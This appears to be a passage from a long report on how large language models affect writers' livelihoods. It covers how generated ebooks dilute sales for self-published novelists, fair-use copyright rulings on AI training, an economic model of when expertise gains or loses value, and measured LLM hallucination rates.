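Referrals are harder to fake, because the person who recommends a writer risks their own reputation, but they exclude anyone without contacts in the trade. A commenter on *When Fluency Is Free* expects people to give more of their attention to friends, colleagues and established communities. The commenter cites figures from an email software vendor showing that replies to unsolicited emails fell from about 8.5% in 2019 to 3.4% in 2026. This is weak evidence about AI, because the vendor sells a product for email and the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT. But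 copywriters and ghostwriters who find clients by writing to strangers have reason to worry about the decline.

Interviews were the most popular alternative among recruiters surveyed by Cowgill and colleagues. A conversation can reveal whether a writer understands the proposal, but an editor can't interview everyone who sends one. The researchers also warn that employers may rely on demographic traits instead. Something similar happened in the United States after reforms stopped employers from using applicants' criminal records.

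Verifying sources suits journalism best because it tests the reporting itself. A newcomer with a real interviewee can pass as easily as a famous writer. But checking takes staff time that many publications no longer have, and strict rules can exclude certain stories, since someone exposing their employer may refuse to send a copy of their passport.

**Paid trials** are the most open to people with neither a record nor contacts. They have to include something that a model can't do alone, such as an interview or a discussion of why the writer left something out, because an article written at home tests the writer and the model together. They are also expensive. If one applicant in five is strong, as in the earlier example, a client who pays $150 per trial will spend $750 on average to find one strong writer. That might seem reasonable to a company that needs a regular writer for a year, but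 not to an editor who wants a single article. Unpaid trials shift the cost to the applicants and favour those who can afford to work for nothing.

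## What a flood of generated books does to other authors' sales

An editor who distrusts a pitch can ask for sources or a paid trial, but nobody checks self-published books this way. Anyone can upload a novel to Kindle Direct Publishing, Amazon's self-publishing service, at almost no cost, and readers have to find what they want among everything else on sale. A large number of generated books could therefore hurt other authors by making their work harder to find, even if few people like the generated books.

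### How a book that hardly sells can cost others money

Generated books compete with other books for readers' limited time and for a limited number of prominent places. A page of Amazon's search results shows 16 titles, and a bestseller list has a fixed length. Authors also share the money from Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that costs about $12 a month and covers roughly half of recent ebooks. Amazon pays them from a common fund according to how many pages subscribers read. Unless the fund grows, every page read in a generated book leaves less money for the other authors in the scheme.

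Suppose 1,000 readers each buy one of 100 new romances, so the average romance sells ten copies. Then 200 generated romances appear, and a reader is only a tenth as likely to choose any one of them as a human-written one. Together they attract as many readers as 20 human-written books would, so the 1,000 purchases now spread over the equivalent of 120 books. The average human-written romance sells 8.3 copies, a sixth fewer than before, and the average generated one sells about 0.8.

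Dilution is a fall in the sales and attention each work receives because new works arrive faster than demand grows. If readers bought cheap new romances in addition to the books they already buy, human-written romances would sell as many copies as before. Only sales data can show how many purchases of the new books are additional and how many replace purchases of other authors' books.

### Three times as many new books

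Monthly ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). More than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text, and readers used those books less than other books.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, the two economists ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through the AI detector Pangram and scaled up the results to represent all of Amazon's new ebooks. The table gives their annual figures. The fourth column is calculated from the second and third.

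| Year | New ebooks | Share with AI text | Books without AI text | Readers' gain from the AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | About 0% | 1.29 million | – |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

Nearly all the growth in releases came from books with AI text, and it varied widely by category. From the busiest month of 2022 to the busiest month of 2025, releases rose about ninefold in travel, fivefold in self-help and threefold in romance, but only 1.3-fold in the literature and fiction category.

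Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales data, so they counted each book's ratings and projected the count to six years after release. Among books from the same category and month, those with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings. Much of this gap arises because new authors and those with less popular earlier books adopted AI most. The gap between books by the same author was smaller, with those containing AI text receiving only about 29% fewer ratings in 2025.

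The last column of the table is the rise in consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay for them. Estimates of this gain have shrunk from one version of the paper to the next:

- **January 2026.** Reimers and Waldfogel's first version used no AI detection. It compared a market made up entirely of books like those of 2020 to 2022 with one made up of books like those of 2023 to 2025. Readers gained 21% from the actual increase in releases and 53% if output tripled, which the abstract summarised as "a quarter to a half".
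- **Spring 2026.** The same kind of comparison gave gains of about 5% and 10% in NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the economics institute that published the paper.
- **May 2026.** The researchers now asked how much readers gained in a given year because the AI books existed alongside all the others. The answer for 2025 was 7%.

The latest abstract says only that the gain was modest, so nobody should still be quoting "a quarter to a half".

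The researchers' conclusion about established authors has become more cautious too. In May they wrote that AI "has not displaced" authors who were active before LLMs. In the latest abstract, they say that these authors have released more books while their output without AI has stayed stable. This finding concerns how much they publish, which could stay stable even if each book earned less.

### What 14,419 self-published novels earned

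The three researchers who ran the MFA contest worked with Xinyue Liu to study book sales directly in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They drew a random sample of self-published genre novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had practically never sold. They then obtained the full text of the rest and ran every chapter through Pangram. One of the five largest publishers supplied daily sales figures up to the end of June 2026.

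The table sorts the 14,419 novels by how much of their text the detector flagged. It covers each book's launch period, meaning any advance orders plus the first 90 days on sale.

| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of titles | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

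On these figures, the average novel with more than 25% AI text sold about half as many copies as the average novel with none. The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the pattern. Novels with more than 50% AI text make up 15.0% of titles and 7.9% of copies sold.

In recent self-published genre fiction, the share of sales going to AI-heavy books rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. This category leaves out older novels and nearly everything from traditional publishers. By the end of the period, AI-heavy books also made up 31% of new entrants to each genre's "Top 25". That list contains the 25 best-ranked books within the sample, many of which would have ranked far below the books on Amazon's own bestseller lists.

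Some AI-heavy books did sell very well. The most successful novel among them grossed $643,000 in its first year from 80,431 copies, and eight titles under one author's name grossed $1.7 million. These sums are the number of copies multiplied by the list price, before Amazon's cut. The sales records don't separate Kindle Unlimited borrowing from ordinary purchases, so the authors may have received much less.

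### How far earnings per book have fallen

Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of sampled novels that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, while their combined revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by about 54%:

8.9 / 19.2 ≈ 0.46

This figure is a poor measure of what happened to authors because the sample contains only books published since January 2023. Every book in it was new in the first quarter, but most were old three years later, and novels usually sell best when they are new.

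Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. Average revenue per selling title starts at $100. By the thirteenth quarter, the 100 new books earn $10,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $24,000, so the average is about $26. That is a 74% fall, even though every novel follows the same earnings pattern and the number of new releases per quarter stays the same.

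The same problem affects a more striking number in the study, the 38.3-fold growth in the total catalogue. Even if the number of releases per quarter had stayed constant, the catalogue would have grown 13-fold over 13 quarters. Quarterly releases averaged about three times their initial number, which is still a very large increase.

The launch comparison avoids most of this difficulty because it gives every book the same 90 days on sale. From 2023 to 2025, the average launch revenue of novels fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven. The second result matters more because poorly selling AI books can't directly lower the average for books without AI text, whereas they would lower the overall average even if no other author lost a sale.

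Authors switching to AI can't explain the fall in average earnings in the "no AI text" group. If the most successful authors had switched, the group's average would have fallen without anyone losing money. But Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to adopt AI, which should have raised the average for the remaining books.

It is less clear that AI caused the decline. Launch revenue rose in 2024, for books both with and without AI text, before it fell in 2025. AI text was already spreading quickly in 2024, so dilution can't be the only factor. These averages also depend heavily on a few hits, and a single bestseller can change a genre's result for the year.

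Chakrabarty and colleagues point to the exception, a genre group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text appeared last and was least common in this group, and launch revenue for its novels without AI text rose by 35%. They argue that a general slump would have affected this group too. But a single genre group is a weak control, because a boom in fantasy could also explain the rise.

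Two other comparisons add less than they seem to:

- **Places in the rankings.** Where AI-heavy books were rarest, novels with no AI text held about 88% of the Top 25 places in the sample. Where they were most common, the figure was about 63%. Some of this is arithmetic. If more of the books on sale contain AI text, books without it will hold fewer places even when rankings are a matter of luck.
- **Kindle Unlimited.** In genres where more books belong to the scheme, the lead in sales share that novels without AI text held over AI-heavy ones was 8.5 percentage points smaller. This fits the idea of a shared pool, but it compares only a few genres that differ in many other ways. The researchers themselves don't treat it as an effect of the subscription.

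Detection errors probably matter less, at least when the detector mistakes human writing for generated text. Pangram's published false-alarm rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied independently to each of 200 passages in a novel, about 8% of entirely human novels would contain at least one flagged passage and land in the middle group, and hardly any would have 25% of their passages flagged.

Undetected AI text is a bigger worry, since Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts written by fine-tuned models in the MFA contest. The newer version used here may do better, but some novels in the "no AI text" group could still be machine-written. The group also includes novels whose authors had a model plan the plot but wrote every sentence themselves.

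### Whether authors can publish as much as ever and earn less

The two studies measured different things, although their findings look contradictory. One finds no sign that established authors are giving up, and the other finds that books without AI text earn less.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | All kinds of ebook on Amazon | Self-published genre novels with at least some sales |
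| Text checked | First 1,000 words or so | Whole book |
| Share with AI text | More than half of 2025 releases | 37% of 2023–26 releases, 20% with more than 25% |
| Measure of success | Ratings, projected forward | Copies sold and revenue |
| AI books compared with others | 61% fewer ratings | About half as many copies |
| Effect on other authors | Output without AI stable | Launch revenue down in seven of eight genres |

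The studies agree that AI books have multiplied, that the average one does much worse than a human-written book, and that the gap has been closing. They differ on how common AI text is because the study of novels left out travel guides and self-help books, which contain a lot of it, as well as books that nobody buys.

Authors' output can hold steady even as their earnings fall. Take an author who used to publish two novels a year and make $4,000 from each. If each novel now makes $3,000, the author can write a third and earn $9,000 instead of $8,000, but with much more work. Other authors may carry on because a series is unfinished or because they never wrote mainly for money. A fall in income might take years to reduce the number of books published.

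A more awkward disagreement concerns how human-written books are doing. In the May version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel found that the typical human-written book kept attracting about as many ratings as before. If so, it is hard to see why such books would earn less. One possible explanation is that their method gives most weight to ordinary books, while average revenue depends on bestsellers, which could be earning less even if ordinary books do as badly as before. Their ratings for recent books are also partly projections, since a novel from late 2025 had been on sale for only a few months when they counted.

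Their estimate of readers' gains in fact implies some loss to other authors. Their model contains a number, σ, between 0 and 1. When it is near 0, AI books mostly attract reading that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and when it is near 1, they mostly take readers from other new books. As long as new books are a small part of everything people could choose to do, the AI books' share of reading, *f*, is related to the gain in consumer surplus, *g*, by

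1 + *g* = (1 − *f*)^−(1 − σ)

With the researchers' preferred σ of 0.443, the 7.23% gain for 2025 implies that AI books attracted a share *f* of about 12% of the reading of that year's releases. Other books then have (1 − *f*)^σ, or about 95%, of the readers they would otherwise have had. This loss of about 5% ranges from 3% to 9% under the other values of σ that the researchers tried. They took σ from their earlier research, so the loss is calculated from an assumption and has not been observed. But it shows that a finding of no displacement of authors is compatible with a moderate loss of sales.

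The evidence makes some dilution of the market for self-published genre fiction likely, but its size is uncertain, and the 54% figure should not be used to estimate it. The likely dilution counts against the strict form of low-end replacement, which predicts that authors who don't use AI will earn as much as before from good books. Even if readers would prefer an author's novel to a generated one, as they may well do in a blind test, the author can lose sales because fewer readers come across it.

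### Hundreds of books a year, and Amazon's rules

An author who goes by "Coral Hart" used chatbots to write and publish more than 200 romance novels in one year, under 21 pen names. The books reportedly sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of about 250 each. Few traditional publishers would publish a novel that they expected to sell only 250 copies, but selling that few can be worthwhile when each book takes so little work.

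Publishing many books doesn't guarantee many sales. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT. Some have never sold a copy. One author in Reimers and Waldfogel's data had 456 titles with 37 ratings in total.

Most people who try AI publish far more slowly than this. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 author names for up to a year after their first AI-heavy novel. Only 385 released another in that time, and 287 of those increased their monthly output. The busiest quarter of the 385 produced about 60% of the later AI-heavy books. The true concentration is probably higher, because an author with 21 pen names is counted as 21 authors.

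Amazon has two rules that might be expected to limit the flood:

- **The upload limit.** An author can add at most ten new books a week, according to Krass. Coral Hart averaged about four. At ten a week, roughly 7,000 people could produce all the 300,000 ebooks that appeared each month in late 2025. The limit stops the most extreme cases but does little about the total.
- **The disclosure rule.** Authors must tell Amazon if a tool created the text, images or translation, even if they edited the result heavily. They needn't report it if they wrote the text themselves and used AI only to help. Amazon doesn't pass the information on to buyers.

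Readers were not told whether any of the 14,419 novels contained AI text, so a reader who wants to avoid generated books has to guess from a short preview. Traditional publishers can refuse a book, as Hachette did when it cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspected AI use, but that affects only the books they publish themselves.

### Dilution as an argument in copyright law

Authors who can't keep generated books off the market may still seek money from AI companies. Copyright doesn't protect a genre or a style, so a novelist can't sue merely because someone has published a similar romance. Authors have instead sued the companies for copying books without permission to train their models.

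The companies' main defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for it, to which dilution is relevant.

The leading discussion is in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal district court in Northern California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria considered three ways in which this might have harmed their sales:

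1. **The model could reproduce the books.** It couldn't, to any useful extent. Neither side's expert got Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of them.
2. **The authors lost licence fees for training.** Chhabria rejected this as circular, because any unpaid use costs the owner a fee if one assumes that the owner had a right to charge for it.
3. **The model could flood the market with competing books.** Chhabria called this argument "potentially winning", but the authors had barely raised it and offered no evidence.

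Meta therefore won, though Chhabria stressed that the ruling applied only to these thirteen authors and didn't make such training lawful in general. In a passage quoted by Publishers Weekly, he wrote that authors "will often win" if they have better evidence about the market.

He expected generated books to hurt some authors more than others. They would probably not affect Agatha Christie's sales, because her readers want her books in particular, but they might "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed". He thought they threatened typical romance and spy novels more than literary classics, and lesser-known biographies of a president more than a famous one.

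Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup of the same court had dismissed this concern in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also creates competition for existing authors. Chhabria replied that teaching schoolchildren, unlike training a model, does not enable one person to produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, present their study as the evidence that was missing in *Kadrey*. It addresses Judge Chhabria's question about what AI books do to other books' sales, but leaves at least two gaps. First, Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which companies trained their models only on text they were free to use. Such models would also produce books, though probably worse ones, and we can't learn from either study how many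 fewer there would be. Second, the sales data cover self-published novelists, while the authors who sue are often famous. Those in the main case now before a court include George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, who by Chhabria's reasoning have relatively little to fear from market dilution.

In the same study, 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy novels consisted of phrases of at least five words that also appear in a handful of existing books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Krass describes this as a high degree of copying, but the researchers say their measure can't show that any passage came from a particular book. The figure was almost 38% for top-earning novels with no AI text and 19% for prizewinning and shortlisted literary fiction, so the measure may reflect how formulaic popular fiction is more than copying.

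Later rulings haven't settled the matter. In September 2026 a federal appeals court decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, the first appeals ruling on AI training. It held that ROSS had no fair use defence for training a legal search engine on material derived from Thomson Reuters' legal research service, according to R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026). ROSS was building a direct competitor to the service it copied from, which is a simpler kind of harm than thousands of strangers publishing novels with a general-purpose chatbot.

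The next test of the dilution argument may come in New York, where a federal court is considering the combined lawsuits of newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026) reports in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that outside groups have filed 56 briefs, at least 44 of which discuss dilution. Kang's organisation, the Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition" and worries that a rule made for AI would later restrict human authors who learn from existing books. The Association of American Publishers replies that its members could lose revenue and visibility to AI-generated books built on the members' books.

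Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, objects that copyright gives rights to individual owners, so it is poorly suited to addressing a speculative harm to authors as a group. He accepts that indirect substitution might count in some circumstances. Copyright Alliance (2026), which sides with authors, also argues that a real market for training licences exists, a theory Chhabria rejected.

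Even a clear win for the authors would probably not reduce the number of generated books. Chhabria expected companies that lose on fair use to pay for licences and carry on. The money would go to people whose books the companies had copied, so a novelist who published a first book after training ended would receive nothing, despite facing the same crowded market.

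## When expertise gains value and when it loses it

Authors who face a crowded market often hear that they should sell something a language model can't generate. The argument behind this advice has four premises:

1. When almost anyone can supply something at almost no cost, buyers stop paying much for it.
2. LLMs have made fluent prose that cheap.
3. Some texts also need knowledge or judgment that few people have and that LLMs can't supply well enough.
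4. Buyers want those texts and can recognise them.

If all four are true, money should move from writers who supply fluency to people who supply expertise. The blind tests and the fall in freelance demand support the first two, at least for short texts. The third is in dispute. The fourth is less certain than it sounds, because in the pitch experiment even readers who had hired or invested in a field could barely tell its experts from novices.

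Those people need not be writers, as the investor who wrote an opinion article with AI shows. The argument also leaves out how writers are paid. Most charge a single fee for fluency and expertise together. When fluency becomes nearly free, the expertise might earn more or the whole fee might fall, and the four premises don't establish which.

### Which tasks the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025) theorize in *Expertise* that automation can raise or lower wages, depending on which tasks it takes over. If a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, workers spend their time on harder work that fewer people can do, and their wages rise. If it takes over the hard tasks, many more people can do what is left, and wages fall.

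The two MIT researchers rank tasks by the expertise they require, *t*, and workers by the expertise they have, *e*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A worker can do a task only if *e* ≥ *t*. Tasks at or below 0 are generic ones that practically any adult can do, such as greeting customers. Machines can do every task between 0 and *I*, so *I* rises as automation advances.

Each occupation combines its hardest task, φ, with easier ones. Workers must do everything in the job that machines can't, so a worker can hold it only if

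φ ≤ max(*e*, *I*)

Machines' share of the tasks is

α = min(φ, *I*) / [φ + θ(1 − φ)]

where θ sets how much generic work jobs contain. A qualified worker with *k* units of machinery then produces

*y* = [1/(1 − α)]^(1 − α) × (η*k*/α)^α

where η is how productive machines are compared with people. The worker's own expertise doesn't appear in this last formula. It determines who can do the job but not how well they do it, which is a drastic simplification for writing.

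Autor and Thompson's main example is a pair of clerical jobs. Suppose the hardest task of an inventory clerk, such as working out prices, has a difficulty of 0.3, and the hardest task of an accounting clerk, such as tracing a discrepancy, has a difficulty of 0.6. At first, 70% of workers could do the inventory job and 40% could do the accounting job. Then software takes over every task up to 0.3. With θ at 1.5, the value in the paper's illustrations, the software now does 22% of the inventory clerk's tasks and 25% of the accounting clerk's. The two jobs are almost equally exposed, but anyone can now do the inventory job, while 60% of workers still can't do the accounting job.

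In the model, automation raises the wage in an occupation by making workers more productive at the tasks that remain, until it reaches the occupation's hardest task. Then new workers enter, employment jumps, and the wage drops to the level of generic work. Employment in occupations that still require expertise stays constant, so it falls only relative to employment in those that have just become easy.

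Exposure therefore can't be used to predict whether a writer will gain or lose, because it doesn't measure whether the tasks an LLM speeds up were the ones that kept other people out of the profession.

### Two clerks and 303 occupations

The two clerical jobs did move in opposite directions between 1980 and 2018. The wages below are adjusted for inflation, and the last column is the change in wages multiplied by the change in employment.

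| | Hourly wage | People employed | Total hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | 1.62 million to 1.11 million (−32%) | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) | 0.54 million to 1.48 million (+175%) | +139% |

Accounting clerks became better paid, but their numbers fell so much that the occupation's total earnings fell slightly. Similarly, expertise could become more valuable to each writer who has it while the writing profession shrinks.

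Other things also affected these jobs, such as Amazon's growth into the second-largest private employer in the United States, which Autor and Thompson mention in *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for general readers. Online retail would have created many warehouse jobs regardless of any change in the skill they required.

In a broader test in the original paper, Autor and Thompson compared official American job descriptions for 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared, survived or been added. They measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, because specialists develop words for things that other people seldom discuss. "Luminance", for example, is almost 1,000 times rarer than "color".

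When an occupation's average expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations in a decade, its wages tended to rise by about 1.8% and its employment to fall by about 5%, relative to other occupations. Occupations with 10% more tasks, by contrast, tended to have wages about 3% higher and employment about 14% higher.

These results support the theory, but changes in expertise account for only about 4% of the differences in wage growth that remain after controlling for the number of tasks and the broad type of occupation.

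To look for evidence of cause and effect, the researchers also calculated how much each occupation's average expertise would change if it lost all its routine tasks, which computers were taking over in that period. Wages fell where the routine tasks had been the hard part of the job and rose where they had been the easy part. But the expected effect on employment appeared only when they left out four occupations that had shrunk dramatically, including telephone operators.

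Leaving out those four matters if the aim is to learn about writing. The model assumes that every occupation keeps some tasks that machines can't do. When a telephone exchange connects calls automatically, hardly anything remains for less skilled workers to take over, so wages and employment can both collapse.

The theory also assumes that customers buy much more of something when it becomes cheaper. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk could do more and firms needed only so much accounting. Demand for writing may be limited too, because readers have only so much time, as the book market shows.

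### A reporter, a medical writer and a content writer

Autor and Thompson's data end in 2018, before LLMs were in wide use, so applying the theory to writers is an extrapolation. Their essay gives one example close to writing. Proofreading is an inexpert task for a professor but an expert one for an editorial assistant. Software that proofreads well gives the professor more time for research, but it removes much of the reason to hire the assistant.

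Drafting can likewise be the easy or the hard part of a job. The invented scores in the table below rate the difficulty of the seven writing tasks, from 1 to 10, for an investigative reporter, a specialist who writes about drug trials, and a freelancer who writes blog posts and product pages.

| Task | Investigative reporter | Medical writer | Content writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding things out | 9 | 6 | 2 |
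| Judging what matters | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Structuring | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Drafting | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Polishing | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Checking | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Taking responsibility | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| **Average of all seven** | 6.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| **Average without structuring, drafting and polishing** | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| **Average without judging and checking as well** | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If LLMs take over structuring, drafting and polishing, all three writers have the same exposure of three sevenths. But the average difficulty of their remaining work rises for the reporter and the medical writer and falls for the content writer.

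**The investigative reporter's** expertise gains value at each stage, because the hardest part of the job is getting people to reveal things. Niko McCarty writes on the Asimov blog that investigative reporters have quite good long-term prospects, at least until robots get better at "navigating the real world". But reporters will earn more for this skill only if someone can afford to pay for it, and McCarty also notes that dozens of major news outlets had cut staff within a single year, usually by 10% or more.

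LLMs may also bring new competitors into professional writing. Autor and Thompson rank all expertise on a single scale, so in their model anyone who can do the hardest task in a job can do all the others. Real people can be good at one part of a job and bad at another. A retired detective may have excellent sources but write terribly, and an LLM removes the obstacle that kept such a person out of journalism.

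**The medical writer's** expertise gains value at first but may lose it later. While LLMs only draft, the writer can spend more time deciding whether a trial supports the company's claim and checking that the numbers in the text match the data. If LLMs come to do those tasks reliably, the average difficulty of the remaining tasks drops from 6.8 to 4.5, and many more people could do the job. Wages in the model follow a similar path, rising until automation reaches the hardest task. Even before that point, the writer faces competition from doctors and researchers who know the subject and no longer need help with the prose.

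**The content writer's** expertise loses value straight away, because drafting was the hardest part of the job. The theory predicts lower pay but more people doing the work. The number of content-writing posts on Upwork has fallen, however, which fits the second prediction badly. One explanation is that more people are doing the work, but they are shop owners and marketing assistants, whom nobody counts as writers. Another is that content writers are closer to telephone operators than to inventory clerks, and little of their job will be left for anyone to do.

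A more serious attempt to apply the theory would replace the invented scores with measured ones, but Autor and Thompson's method suits writing badly. It relies on specialised vocabulary, and official descriptions of judgment tend to use ordinary words, so it is likely to underestimate the judgment on which the expertise argument heavily depends. Autor and Thompson found that executives' tasks, such as "improve efficiency", get implausibly low scores, and "decide which stories to publish" probably would too.

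### LLMs that have expertise of their own

The medical writer's position depends on the third premise, that LLMs can't supply the expertise themselves. That premise is harder to defend than it was when most of the freelance data were collected. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and has helped solve long-standing open problems. The page also announces two new results on the gaps between prime numbers. Research mathematics counts as expertise because few people can do it and it takes many years to learn.

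Much of experts' skill was hard to automate because it can't be put into words. People can recognise a friend's face in a baby photograph or make a compelling argument without being able to state the rules they follow, so programmers couldn't write those rules into software. In their essay, Autor and Thompson argue that modern AI has largely overcome this obstacle because it learns from examples. They expect that AI systems that can diagnose complex conditions may lower doctors' wages and allow nurses to do more. By the same reasoning, an LLM that can evaluate a drug trial may lower the pay of specialist medical writers and let generalists do their work.

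The advantage experts gain from working with an AI may also be temporary. Teams of people and computers briefly played better chess than either could alone, but the computers soon improved until the human partner no longer helped.

LLMs' success in mathematics doesn't prove that they have good editorial judgment. People can check a proof line by line, but they have no comparable way to check whether an editor chose the right story. Even so, it is risky for a writer to plan a career around the hope that LLMs won't develop good judgment. There are stronger reasons why buyers might keep paying people.

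### Unpublished facts and responsibility

An LLM can't report a fact that exists only in somebody's memory. If a nurse has noticed that a hospital alters its records, a reporter has to find the nurse, earn their trust and protect their identity. An LLM doesn't get this information by becoming better at mathematics or medicine. This is the best argument for original reporting, and it doesn't require denying anything LLMs currently do well.

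The advantage of original reporting may not last long after publication, however. Once the story is online, a chatbot with web search can summarise it for readers who never visit the newspaper's site. A newspaper that paid for months of work may have only hours to profit from it exclusively. Original reporting can therefore be scarce and valuable to the public without earning the reporter more. Publications that charge subscribers, or clients who want research for private use, can keep more of its value.

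Taking responsibility for a text is a less secure source of income. Somebody has to answer for a wrong dose in a leaflet or a false accusation in an article, but the company or publisher usually already does. A writer adds something only by making such errors less likely, which requires knowing enough to notice them. So the value of taking responsibility depends largely on how often LLMs make mistakes and how hard those mistakes are to spot.

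### How often LLMs guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks them factual questions on a wide range of subjects. Its hallucination rate measures how often they answer wrongly instead of admitting that they don't know. The first two rates below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The others date from the time of its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026).

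| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

A rate of 59% applies only to questions that the model fails to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose one LLM answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. About 24 of its 84 answers, or 29%, are wrong. If another LLM answers only 50 correctly but gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, two of its 52 answers are wrong.

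An LLM with more factual knowledge can therefore be more dangerous to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more than any other model in the table, but Artificial Analysis ranks it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual knowledge. A content writer's client may not care about an occasional wrong date, but a drug company that uses an LLM like the first one in the example needs someone who can find 24 errors mixed in with 60 correct answers that sound just as confident.

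These rates overstate the problem in everyday use, because the questions are difficult and test what a model can recall, while many products can look things up. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so the new rates aren't comparable with older ones.

The unreliability of LLMs is a poor long-term defence for writers because some LLMs guess much less than others. A client can switch to one of those, and developers can reduce guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's improvement partly to fewer hallucinations.

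A cautious LLM still leaves work for an expert. In the example, the second LLM gives only two wrong answers, but it leaves 48 questions unanswered. A client who needs those answers needs someone who knows them or can find them. As LLMs guess less, experts may spend less time correcting text and more time supplying what is missing.

### Whether a freelancer's credentials measure depth

Freelancers' credentials seem to count for less on Upwork, where Siddiq and Zhang found that demand in exposed work moved away from freelancers with strong profiles and towards cheaper ones. One might expect the opposite if expertise were becoming more valuable.

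One possible explanation is that credentials on a profile are a poor guide to depth of expertise. By Autor and Thompson's measure, education and expertise overlap surprisingly little. In 1980, Americans with postgraduate degrees worked in occupations on average only half a standard deviation more expert than those of people who hadn't finished high school. The true gap is probably larger, because the measure favours technical trades such as electrical work and underrates executives.

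Expertise also goes with higher pay among occupations whose workers have similar education. After allowing for education and the broad type of occupation, Autor and Thompson found that one standard deviation more expertise went with about 7% higher wages in 1980 and 13% in 2018. In their essay, they give figures of 16% and 31% and say that these allow for the same factors, but the results in their paper show that these figures don't.

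It is also possible that clients on a freelance marketplace rarely need deep expertise. Someone who wants ten posts about dog food has little reason to pay extra for a writer with a doctorate in veterinary science. In that case, the freelance data would show credentials losing value in small, simple jobs but provide little evidence about specialists who work directly for hospitals, law firms or manufacturers.

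The most worrying explanation for specialists is that clients do need subject knowledge but now get enough of it from an LLM. If so, the decline in the value of credentials is an early sign that the third premise is failing. The Upwork records can't rule this out, because they show whom clients hired but not what the job required or what the client could already do with a chatbot.

Expert writers also have to find buyers who can recognise their expertise. A medical director at a drug company can probably tell from a short conversation whether a writer understands clinical trials. A small business owner who wants an article about diabetes probably can't, and has little except price to compare writers by. Expertise is therefore most likely to earn a premium from buyers who have some themselves, but those buyers are also the best equipped to use an LLM instead of a writer.

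## How the work of staff writers, editors and ghostwriters changes

Data from freelance marketplaces doesn't show when writers in a marketing department stop drafting and start correcting a model's drafts. The main evidence about such writers comes from surveys, case studies and their own accounts. This evidence is less useful than marketplace data for measuring lost work, but more useful for finding out who now does which tasks.

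### How many writers draft with a model

In *AI and the Writing Profession*, Bernoff (2025) analysed answers from 1,190 working writers and editors and, separately, 291 fiction authors. He ran the survey for Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds ghostwriters for clients. The survey's sponsors, including writers' newsletters and the Professional Speechwriters Association, helped circulate it. The 1,190 writers and editors had a median income of $91,200, well above the official median for American writers, so the survey probably under-represents people who are struggling or have left the trade.

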